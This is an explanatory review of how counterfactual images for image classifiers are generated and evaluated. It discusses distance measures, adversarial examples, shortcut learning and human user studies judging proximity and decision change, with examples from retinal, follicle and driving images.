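# Human user studies of counterfactual images: judging proximity and decision change, and the role of domain expertise

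## Counterfactual images and why people are asked to judge them

A counterfactual image is an input image edited so that an image classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class. Researchers use such images to explain classifiers, reasoning that a classifier relies on whatever had to change in the picture to change its decision. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals...*, worked with photographs of the back of the eye. The classifier labelled one photograph of a healthy retina as healthy with a confidence of 0.90. An algorithm then edited the photograph until the classifier labelled it as diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, with a confidence of 1.00. The edited version has new lesions that resemble the small bleeds and deposits an eye doctor would look for.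 The blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) are largely unchanged, so the picture still looks like the same eye.

An image classifier takes in an image and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its decision is the class with the highest probability. The target class is the one to which the edit should move that decision, here diabetic retinopathy. Decision change means that the decision moves from the original class to the target class. A computer checks this by running the classifier on the edited image, and the flip rate is the share of edited images that pass. Proximity is how close the edited image stays to the original, which one can compute as a distance or ask a person to judge. Realism is how well the edited image can pass for a real one of its kind.

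*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which edits brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, uses two of these as its main criteria. The classifier should predict a different class, and the image should stay as similar as possible to the original. A computer can calculate both, but neither covers realism, which is much of the reason for using human judges.

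A saliency map, an older way to explain an image classifier, is a heatmap laid over the unaltered image to mark the regions that most influenced the decision. A counterfactual image shows how the image would have to differ for the decision to change. This difference matters most when a classifier has learned the wrong thing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans...* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in the corner of chest X-rays and hardly on the lungs. A heatmap would highlight the marker. A counterfactual image would change the marker and leave the lungs alone, showing that changing the marker is enough to change the decision. A radiologist would see no pneumonia in that image, because an edit that changes the classifier's decision need not change how a person reads the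 image.

### Searching for the edit

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give a form of it for images. The algorithm looks for the edited image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

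(b(x′) − p)² + λ‖x − x′‖₁

Here x is the original image, x′ is the edited image, and b(x′) is the probability the classifier gives the target class for x′. The number p is the probability the researcher wants, usually close to 1. The first term is therefore large while the classifier gives the target class a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches p. The second term measures the distance between the two images by adding up the absolute differences at each pixel (the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance), which favours edits that leave most pixels untouched. To find x′, the algorithm works out for every pixel which small change would lower the sum of the two terms, makes those changes, and repeats.

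The weight λ determines how much distance counts against an edit. In an invented example, the unedited photograph has a probability of 0.10 for the target class, p is 1, and the algorithm can choose between two edits.

| Candidate | Distance | Probability of target class | Sum at λ = 0.001 | Sum at λ = 0.01 | Sum at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited original | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
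| Light edit | 20 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| Heavy edit | 60 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6.00 |

When the weight on distance is lowest, the heavy edit is best. At the middle weight, the light edit is best, and it still changes the decision if there are only two classes. At the highest weight, leaving the image unchanged is best, so the method fails to produce a counterfactual. In the 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues attach λ to the first term instead, so a higher λ there gives more weight to changing the decision and relatively less to distance.

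The same trade-off appears in the retinal photographs, where Ilanchezian and colleagues varied a weight that plays the role of λ in the formula above. At 0.7 or 0.5, the algorithm added a few small lesions to a healthy eye, some of them indistinct. At 0.3 the lesions were sharper and more numerous. At 0.2 it added large bright lesions and also began to alter the blood vessels. The classifier labelled almost all the images as diseased at every setting from 0.7 down to 0.3, so the flip rate is little help in choosing among those settings. No single weight suited both directions. When the algorithm changed diseased eyes to healthy ones, the higher weights left traces of the lesions, while 0.2 removed them but somewhat degraded the vessels.

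The formula does not require a realistic picture, so an algorithm that adjusts pixels one by one can produce an image that no camera would take. Most current methods for images therefore use a generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in its training set. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, an August 2024 overview by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, covers two older families, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, and describes diffusion models as the state of the art. To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to real images step by step until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. Starting from pure noise, the trained network produces a plausible image, but not one of a particular patient or a chosen class. To get a counterfactual, Ilanchezian and colleagues start from a partly noised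 copy of the original, which preserves its layout. At each denoising step, they change the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the target class (the classifier's gradient) and penalise distance from the original, while the diffusion model moves the result towards images that look real. The procedure took just over a minute per photograph on one graphics processor.

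*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) makes healthy versions of mammograms by inpainting, in which the model redraws part of an image and keeps the rest unchanged.

### Why a flip and a small distance do not suffice

An image can meet both computed criteria and still explain nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify an image by adding a change that people hardly notice, which produces what is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the decision of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

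Their explanation starts with the simplest sort of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attack adds a tiny amount ε to each pixel value whose weight is positive and subtracts ε from each one whose weight is negative, so every change raises the score. If there are n pixel values and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The change to each pixel value stays at ε however large the image is, but the rise in the score grows with n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so if ε is 0.007 and the average weight size is 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because its positive and negative effects cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for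 the same attack to succeed.

An adversarial example scores very well on the formula above because the target probability is high and the distance is minute. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem from the start, calling an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They observed that such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for photographs until researchers could better characterise what a real image is. Kirilenko and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. A counterfactual should make a visible, meaningful change, while an adversarial example should mislead the model without people noticing. They add that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice. Research on adversarial examples continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*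 (2026) describes a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

Requiring the change to be visible would not be enough either. In another experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. A stronger perturbation, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the altered digits, and to them the added pattern looks unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

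Generative models reduce the danger without removing it. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided their diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. The lesions became clear only when the researchers added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. That classifier was less accurate (90.0% against 92.4%), so they combined the two, using the resistant classifier's gradients only to the extent that they roughly agreed with the ordinary one's. They also compared their method with an older one that doesn't use a generative model. From a diseased eye, the older method produced a "healthy" version that the classifier accepted with a confidence of 1.00, slightly higher than the 0.99 for the diffusion method's version. But the older method's image contained visible artefacts where the lesions had been.

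Computed distance may be a poor stand-in for human judgement. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, note that papers use several distance measures, and they knew of no user study confirming which one matches the distance people perceive. In their brain-wave example, one counterfactual was a real recording from the other class, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. Another was synthetic and only 3.88 away, but it contained a spike unlike the real data. They doubted that users would find either plausible, and the smaller distance did not indicate a better explanation.

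Researchers show edited images to people because a participant can say whether the picture still looks like the original and whether it now looks like the target class. Nobody can tell by looking whether the classifier's decision changed, so researchers still need to check that computationally.

### Three levels of evaluation, and how often people take part

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts methods of evaluating explanations into three levels that fit counterfactual images well.

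Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a measurable stand-in for quality, which for counterfactual images means the flip rate and the distance. This costs little and needs no ethical approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the stand-in, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical. The first condition is in doubt here, since *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check the usual metrics against human judgement.

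In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task. Lay participants, with no training in the subject of the images or in machine learning, can usually do it, so a study can recruit many of them at modest cost. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output. They might also say what must change in an input to get a different output, which is close to asking them for their own counterfactual. Such tasks suit general questions about the quality of an explanation, but the answers may not carry over to a clinic.

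In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts, people trained in the subject of the images, do the real task, such as diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened or partial version of the task, so that more experts can take part. This level is the most expensive and gives the strongest evidence, because it tests the system for its intended purpose. As a demanding baseline, they suggest measuring how much explanations written by other humans would have helped. Reader studies, in which clinicians assess images in a structured way, generally belong here, though judging whether a photograph looks real is quite different from treating a patient. In the retinal project, for example, ophthalmologists graded real and edited photographs for disease.

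Most papers have stopped at the first level. In early 2021, Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations for all kinds of data, including images, and found user studies in 36 of them (31%). (Delaney and colleagues cite the total as 127, but the original has 117.) Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people and 7 compared it with a competing method. Many of the other user studies tested only whether a counterfactual is better than no explanation, which does not help anyone choose between algorithms. The share of papers with user studies was also falling as the field grew. The shortage was probably worse for images, since Delaney and colleagues found that most user studies used tabular data such as loan applications.

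These numbers are now five years old, and there seems to be no newer count for counterfactual methods. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still relies on the 2021 survey. Suh, Hurley and colleagues published a broader count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). With a librarian's help, they collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned some form of human testing. They confirmed a study with people in 128 of these, or 0.7% of all the papers collected.

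The figure is best read as a minimum. The published search paired words such as "human" and "user" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and a few others, but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that used only the term "user study" or "reader study". Suh and colleagues allow for such errors and calculate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The share may be higher still in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review of 61 studies, found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of them and that 16 included a reader study.

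Even papers on studies with human participants can give few details about them. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed, 13 did not say how many participants they had. Several relied on two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students in place of the doctors or pilots who would eventually use the system.

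## Proximity: judging whether the image stayed close to the original

Researchers use "proximity" for four properties of an edited image: pixel distance, perceptual distance, preserved identity and the absence of off-target changes. An edit can do well on one and badly on another. A participant asked whether a photograph of a retina and its edited version are close might compare their overall look, check that the blood vessels still branch in the same way, so that this could be the same patient's eye, or look for anything that changed besides the lesions. A computer comparing the two files pixel by pixel would also measure changes that nobody can see.

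### Pixel distance

The two usual pixel measures both start from the difference between the images at each pixel. The L1 distance, which the search formula in the previous section uses, adds up the sizes of these differences. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

L1 = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original image and x′ᵢ is its value in the edited image. An invented example compares three ways of editing a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

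| Edit | Pixels changed | Change in each | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole image | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Add a spot of 10 by 10 pixels | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| Make the same 100 changes at scattered places | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |

The brightened image is twice as far from the original as the image with the spot under L1, but under L2 the image with the spot is five times as far away as the brightened one. The order reverses because L2 squares each change. The squares of 10,000 changes of 0.01 add up to only 1, while the squares of 100 changes of 0.5 add up to 25. A viewer would probably notice only the spot, so L2 gives the more sensible order here. An adversarial change of 0.007 in every pixel would have an L1 of 70 and an L2 of 0.7, so L1 would rank an invisible change as larger than the spot.

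The last two rows have identical distances because neither formula depends on where the changed pixels are. A viewer would see one blotch in the first case and scattered specks in the second. In a retinal image, the blotch might look like a bleed and the specks like camera noise.

Blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its L2 distance only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Raw distances also grow with the size of the image. If the grey image had 200 by 200 pixels, the same faint brightening would have an L1 of 400 and an L2 of 2. Distances from two papers are therefore comparable only if the images have the same resolution and the same scale of pixel values.

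### Perceptual distance

Zhang and colleagues designed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance measure, to match human judgments of which images look alike. It compares a neural network's internal representations of two images. Learning to classify photographs has made the network respond to edges, textures and shapes.

To compute LPIPS, one runs both images through the network and records the activations, the numbers that its units output, at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, uses five layers of a network called VGG16. At each position in a layer there is one activation per channel, and a channel is roughly a detector for one kind of pattern. One scales the activations at each position to a common length, multiplies every channel by a learned weight, and takes the squared difference between the two images. Averaging over the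 positions in a layer and adding up the layers gives the distance:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(p) − y′ₗ(p))‖²

In this formula, l is the layer, Nₗ is the number of positions in it, and yₗ(p) and y′ₗ(p) are the scaled activations of the two images at position p. The symbol ⊙ means that the weights wₗ apply channel by channel.

The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them from online workers. In the main task, a worker saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and flaws typical of images made by neural networks.

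Two people judging the same patches agreed 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. L2 matched people's choices in 63.2% of cases. Before any fitting to the human judgements, three classification networks matched them in 67.0% to 68.9% of cases, closing about 36% to 53% of the gap between L2 and the agreement among people. Fitting the weights raised agreement by a further 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing software.

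This is good evidence that LPIPS registers blur, noise and discolouration better than L2, but weaker evidence about counterfactual images. Zhang and colleagues chose patches of only 64 by 64 pixels partly so that the meaning of the picture would not affect the judgement. They ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, which depends on whether one is thinking of colour or shape. Counterfactual images raise the same difficulty, since one participant may judge similarity by the patient and another by the disease. The patches also came from ordinary photographs, so using LPIPS on X-rays or retinal images assumes that its agreement with human judgements carries over.

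### The same person, with nothing else changed

Neither distance reliably indicates whether an image preserves identity. Putting a large hat on a face changes many pixels but leaves the person recognisable, while slightly reshaping the eyes and mouth changes far fewer and may produce a stranger. For medical images, preserving identity means that the scan could still come from the same patient, and at least one study has asked radiology residents to rate this.

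An edit can also keep the person recognisable but make an off-target change, altering something it should have left alone. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a collection of face photographs in which most of the older people are men and most of the younger ones are women. A model trained on these photographs may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older, because age and gender are correlated in the data. Off-target changes can mislead people about what a classifier relies on, as background changes did in the Two4Two study, which used computer-generated animals.

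Researchers have tried to count off-target changes automatically. One measure for faces is the mean number of attributes changed, which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, list among earlier attempts to measure how sparing an edit is. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) has a version that needs no list of attributes. A separate network turns each image into d numbers, and Δ is the list of differences between the original's numbers and the edited image's. The score is

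sparsity = (√d − L1(Δ)/L2(Δ)) / (√d − 1)

If d is 100 and only one number changes, L1 and L2 are equal and the score is 1. If four numbers change by the same amount, L1 is twice L2 and the score is 0.89. If all 100 change equally, the score is 0. Doubling every change doesn't change the score. It measures how concentrated an edit is but not how large it is, so replacing one feature completely would score the same as barely changing it.

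Off-target changes are harder to assess when people do the judging. Bender and colleagues show a classifier that changes its decision from "blond" to "non-blond" when their method darkens a person's hair, and also when it adds a beard. A participant would reasonably mark the beard as off-target because it has nothing to do with being blond, but the classifier's response to it is the sort of flaw that counterfactual images should expose. A participant's complaint about an irrelevant change may therefore point to a fault in either the editing method or the classifier. To find out which, a researcher can undo that one change and run the classifier again. If the decision goes back to "blond", the classifier was using the beard.

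### Why stay close at all?

Proximity is meant to remove irrelevant differences between the original image and the counterfactual. Any photograph from the target class, such as one of a different, diseased eye, would change the classifier's decision, but it would differ from the original in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference mattered. Bender and colleagues accept this argument but deny that the smallest distance is therefore the best.

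Their example is a face that the classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". A faint change to scattered pixels would change the decision. They prefer an obvious change to only the mouth, because a person can see and name it. On this view, an edit should change few features but may change them a lot.

They add that an edit chosen only because it changes the decision, such as the smallest one that does, may be adversarial. A classifier's output has small local irregularities, and the search for an edit may exploit one. They argue that using a generative model does not prevent this, because such irregularities also occur among realistic images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports an example in which two diffusion-based methods, DiME and ACE, changed the decision for most images through faint, low-contrast alterations.

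### What people draw when they correct a classifier

This evidence doesn't show what counterfactual images people would make themselves. Delaney and colleagues gave people a pen and an eraser and had them make their own.

The researchers trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on quick sketches of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The classifiers were 98.93% and 97.02% accurate, respectively. For the experiment, the researchers randomly picked 50 of the 107 misclassified digits and 30 of the 447 misclassified drawings. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and another five edited the drawings as a pilot. Each student worked through the whole set in person after three practice trials.

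For each image, the screen showed the label the program had given it and the correct label, for instance 3 and 5. Half of the 42 students had to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly. The other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed" to do so. All five pilot students received the first, neutral instruction.

Four algorithms edited the same images. Min-Edit minimises the formula from the previous section. CEM-PN penalises both L1 and L2, and keeps its edits realistic by using a network trained to reconstruct real images. VLK also pulls its edits towards a prototype, a typical member of the target class, which it computes by averaging the internal representations of five nearby examples. Revise also penalises L1, but it searches inside a generative model and redraws the whole picture, so its result can be quite unlike the original.

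For each image, Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits pixel by pixel into one picture and compared it with the algorithms' versions. The table gives the distance results for the digits. It also gives the classifier's average confidence over many runs with random parts of it switched off, which tests how firmly an edited image belongs to its new class.

| Who or what made the edit | Distance from the original digit | Average confidence, digits | Average confidence, drawings |
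|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | smaller than the students' | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | smaller than the students' | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | smaller than the students' | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise | larger by L1, no reliable difference by L2 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Students | – | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The students changed the digits far more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. The pattern was much the same for the drawings, though Revise often failed to produce a counterfactual for them. Averaging the students' edits can only shrink their distances, so it does not explain the result. If one student blackens one pixel and another blackens its neighbour, each edit has an L2 distance of 1, but their average has two half-grey pixels and an L2 distance of 0.71.

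Students who were told to change as little as possible made significantly smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK.

The researchers then measured how close each edited image came to prototypes of the target class. Their measure, Grad-Cos, rates two images as similar if training the classifier on either one would adjust its weights in the same direction. On both sets of images, the students' edits were closer to the prototypes than those of any algorithm. When the classifier had mislabeled a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly or, in the case of Revise, found no edit. People also completed an unfinished pizza that the classifier had labeled a mushroom.

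Other measures of how typical the edits were gave more mixed results. On a test that flags outliers among the digits, Revise scored 0.32, VLK 0.08 and the students 0.06, where higher is better. When the researchers trained a simple classifier only on the edited digits and tested it on real ones, the students' edits did better than VLK's by less than one percentage point. The results for confidence and prototypes are stronger. A large edit does not ensure high confidence, since Revise moved about as far from the originals as the students did and had the lowest confidence of all.

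Delaney and colleagues take their results as evidence against the assumption behind most counterfactual methods. They accept the philosopher David Lewis's description of a counterfactual as the closest possible world in which something is different, but argue that people judge closeness by meaningful features and take the target class into account. For example, adding a rotor to a helicopter is a small change even if it alters many pixels.

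The experiment shows how people correct errors, not whether they want minimal edits in general. The digit the students saw was a badly written 5, so the obvious remedy was to write a better 5. Someone who asks why a classifier called a healthy retina healthy has a different problem, because the image does not belong to the target class. According to a later summary of the work, Delaney and colleagues themselves proposed that human and machine edits differ because they serve different "explanation goals".

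The tool also made small edits difficult. Students could add or remove ink, whereas an algorithm can shift every pixel by a fraction of a grey level. The published description does not mention showing students the classifier's response while they drew. Without that feedback, students told to make the smallest change needed would have to guess how much was enough, and would probably change more than necessary to be safe. Repeating the experiment with a live display of the classifier's confidence would show how much of the extra distance comes from this guesswork.

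The images were also simple: a digit of 28 by 28 pixels is little more than strokes, while few people could redraw a chest X-ray with a pen. The result for drawings, where the features have names, comes from five students. All 47 participants made edits but rated none, so Delaney and colleagues are inferring from what people produced that they prefer counterfactuals close to prototypes. A participant who would never think of a faint, precise edit might still find it informative when shown one.

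### A game in which the closest counterfactuals taught more

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found an advantage for counterfactuals with small changes, in a task without images. Participants played an online game as keepers of an alien zoo. In each of 12 rounds, they chose how many leaves, up to six, to feed the aliens from each of five plants, and the pack then grew or shrank. After every second round, the game showed them which choices would have given a better result.

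The players did not know the rule, which was that plant 2 made the pack grow only when combined with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5. The other two plants did nothing. A simple model trained on this rule calculated the growth and the counterfactuals. One group saw the closest counterfactual, which was the smallest change to their own choice that would have done better. The other group saw a "plausible" counterfactual, which had to occur in the model's training data and was therefore often further from their choice.

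The players who saw the closest counterfactuals improved faster than those who saw plausible ones, and had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. Kuhl and colleagues had expected players to learn more from the plausible counterfactuals, which would acquaint them with typical cases. The difference between the groups across all 12 rounds was not significant, and the effect of group on the rate of improvement was small.

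Players in both groups found the feedback about equally helpful and usable. The more successful group, which saw the closest counterfactuals, was also no better at explaining the rule. Asked which plants mattered, it classified 2.85 of the five correctly on average, against 3.21 in the group that saw plausible counterfactuals, where guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the group with plausible counterfactuals did reliably better than guessing. Asked which plants did not matter, both groups did better than guessing, with about 3.1 and 3.2 correct. So the closest counterfactuals led to better choices, but not to a better explicit understanding of the rule. Delaney and colleagues cite this study as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds, which fits the questionnaire but leaves out the difference in performance.

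Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual more believable the more it resembles what actually happened. A novice in an alien zoo does not know what is typical there, so typical examples have no special appeal. They also suggest that a near miss may motivate people, and that a larger difference may be harder to take in. This last point seems the most useful for thinking about images. I know what to try next if the better choice differs from mine by two leaves of one plant, but not if it differs in four plants.

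That advantage depends on the player seeing the change. A player sees all five numbers, so a change of one leaf is as easy to see as a change of five. In a photograph, the closest edit may be spread over thousands of pixels and be invisible. Kuhl and colleagues also caution that their plants could vary independently, which real features seldom do, and that all their participants were novices. They say the result needs confirming in a larger sample. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for careless or implausible responses, leaving 40 in one group and 34 in the other.

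The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Kuhl's players learned from changes to a few meaningful quantities, and Delaney's students changed a few meaningful parts. Neither result supports making an edit small only by making it faint.

Evidence from loan applications also suggests that people care about closeness but do not measure it as the standard formulas do. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 online workers compared pairs of changes that would each have turned a rejected application into an approved one. They chose the change with the smaller standard distance in about 64% of cases. The other change in each pair was closer under a set of weights that the researchers had guessed, and several workers disagreed with those weights. In a second study, the researchers used 41 participants' initial choices to estimate how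 hard each person found it to change income, education and other features. When the options were then rated by those personal weights, people chose the closer one 80.2% of the time. People looking at images may also have their own weights, such as counting a new lesion much more than a slightly darker background, although effort matters to a loan applicant and nobody has to carry out an edit to a retina.

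### When the closest image is the wrong one

All of this assumes that fewer changes are better, as long as people can see them. Pan and Bareinboim give a reason to doubt that. To show what a woman in a photograph would look like if she were older, an edit may have to change her hair as well as her skin, because age turns hair grey. An edit that adds wrinkles but keeps her hair brown is closer to the original, yet it may be a worse counterfactual. Her gender should stay the same, because age has no effect on it. Counting changed attributes does not distinguish grey hair from a changed gender, since each adds one to the count.

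Diseases are like age in this respect. Diabetic retinopathy produces small bleeds and deposits, but a classifier might change its decision if only a few bleeds are added. The closest counterfactual would then have bleeds but no deposits. An ophthalmologist could object that the picture is incomplete, even though the edit made no unnecessary changes.

This objection holds if the image is meant to show how this patient's eye would look with the disease. It should then include everything the disease causes, and penalising distance tends to leave some of that out. But if the image is meant to show what the classifier responds to, the incomplete picture is more informative, because it shows that the bleeds were enough to change the classifier's decision. Adding the deposits would hide whether they affect that decision.

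For the second question, Bender and colleagues propose making several counterfactuals from each image and blocking the changes already used. In their illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual removes the bow tie. The method then can't change the bow tie again, and the next counterfactual removes the hat. Each edit stays small, and a person who sees them all learns about more than one feature.

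The first question is harder because photographs alone don't show how grey the hair should turn. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels are almost never enough to determine the correct counterfactual, and that knowing which features cause which others does not fully solve the problem. Their method guarantees only that the features a user has named stay consistent with the assumed causes. Someone therefore has to specify which features should change together, and for a retina that person must know the disease. A lay participant can notice that deposits are missing only if told to expect them, so two people may see the same things in an edit and still give it opposite ratings for closeness.

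## Decision change: what the model does and what the participant sees

Asking whether an edit "changed the class" can mean three things. Suppose a classifier labels photographs taken from a driver's seat "Stop" or "Move", and an algorithm removes a car that blocks the lane in one of them. The question may be whether the classifier's output changes to "Move", whether a participant now sees a road that is clear to drive on, or whether a participant can predict the classifier's output.

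Running the classifier shows only what it outputs, and a single run may not be enough to establish even that. In *V-CECE*, the source of the driving scenes in this example, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) used several versions of Claude, a language model that accepts images, as classifiers. Such a model can give different answers for the same image, so they ran it seven times on each image and took the most frequent answer.

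What a participant sees in an image depends on the picture and on what the participant knows. Participants can report it without being told about the classifier. In masked grading, for example, ophthalmologists classify real and edited photographs without being told which are which. But forecasting the classifier's output requires some idea of how it behaves. A participant who has watched it output "Stop" for several empty roads may see a clear road and still correctly forecast "Stop". Forecasting tasks, which some studies give to lay participants, therefore test understanding of the model more than perception of the image.

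### When the classifier and the participant disagree

Setting forecasts aside, decision change and perceived class change can combine in four ways.

| | Participant sees the target class | Participant does not see the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | Classifier and participant agree: the car disappears, and both switch to "Move" | An adversarial change, a shortcut, or a sign that the participant doesn't know |
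| Decision does not change | A gap in the model, or damage from the edit: the car disappears, but the output is still "Stop" | A weak or irrelevant edit: a building disappears, but the car still blocks the lane |

If the model's decision changes but the participant sees no new class, the edit may be adversarial, like the faint pixel changes that made GoogLeNet misclassify images. It may also have changed a shortcut, a feature that happens to go with the class in the training data. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier trained to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark in the corner, which was bolder in most of the smiling pictures. The classifier learned to use the watermark and sometimes made no use of the mouth. An edit that made only the watermark bolder could change the decision to "smiling" while the face stayed serious.

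The third possibility is that the edit changed the right feature but the participant didn't recognise it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives an example from images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs develop. An edit removes the granulosa cells, which surround the egg, and the classifier's decision changes from a growing follicle to a primordial one, the earliest stage. An expert would agree with the new label, but a lay participant would see that some cells had gone and not know what that meant.

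A lay participant's "no" doesn't show whether the model responded to a sign the participant doesn't know, a shortcut, or an adversarial change. Domain experts can identify the sign, and they can often name a shortcut too, as dermatologists did when they audited skin lesion classifiers, but an adversarial change contains no feature they can name.

The opposite disagreement, in which people see the target class but the classifier's decision doesn't change, suggests that the classifier misses something people consider decisive. In one of the driving scenes, people chose "Move" after a car was removed, but DenseNet, a standard image network, still output "Stop". The edit could also be at fault, because removing a large object often leaves a smudge that people disregard but a classifier may react to. If the classifier labels real photographs of clear roads "Move", the problem probably lies in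 the edited image.

When neither changes, the edit may have been too weak. Such an edit can also serve as a control. If removing buildings never changes the output, the classifier probably doesn't use them.

### True and false counterfactuals

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* makes judging edits part of training. A "teacher", who may be a person, compares the original and edited images and decides which kind of feature changed. If the edit changed the causal feature, which ought to determine the class, the image is a true counterfactual. If it changed only a confounding feature, which merely tends to accompany the class, the image is a false counterfactual. For example, removing granulosa cells from a growing follicle gives a true counterfactual. Enlarging a primordial follicle without adding granulosa cells gives a false one, even though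 the classifier then labels it as growing.

A false counterfactual still changes the classifier's decision. It is called false only because an expert would reject the new label.

The procedure then uses these judgements to correct the classifier. In the version described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), researchers add true counterfactuals to the training data with the target class as their label, and false ones with the label of the original image. The enlarged follicle, for example, is labelled "primordial", which teaches the classifier that size does not determine the stage. The researchers then retrain the classifier, generate new counterfactuals and repeat. Delzer and Bender compared several methods for correcting shortcuts and found this one the most consistently effective, though Bender helped to invent it.

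*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* changes the procedure in two ways. Before the teacher sees an image, a program checks that the classifier's decision changed and that the image resembles the data the classifier is meant for. After the teacher's judgement, the researchers discard the true counterfactuals and train only on the false ones. This is sensible because the classifier already labels true counterfactuals correctly. But the teacher never sees an image in which an expert would recognise the target class and the classifier doesn't, so the procedure cannot find that kind of disagreement.

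The teacher's question also differs slightly from asking whether the target class is visible. An edit could change the causal feature without changing the perceived class, for example by removing a few granulosa cells but leaving enough for an expert to still call the follicle growing. Another edit could remove the cells and also shrink the follicle. The teacher would have to call this a true counterfactual, because the edit changed more than the confounding feature, and the classifier's reliance on size might go unnoticed.

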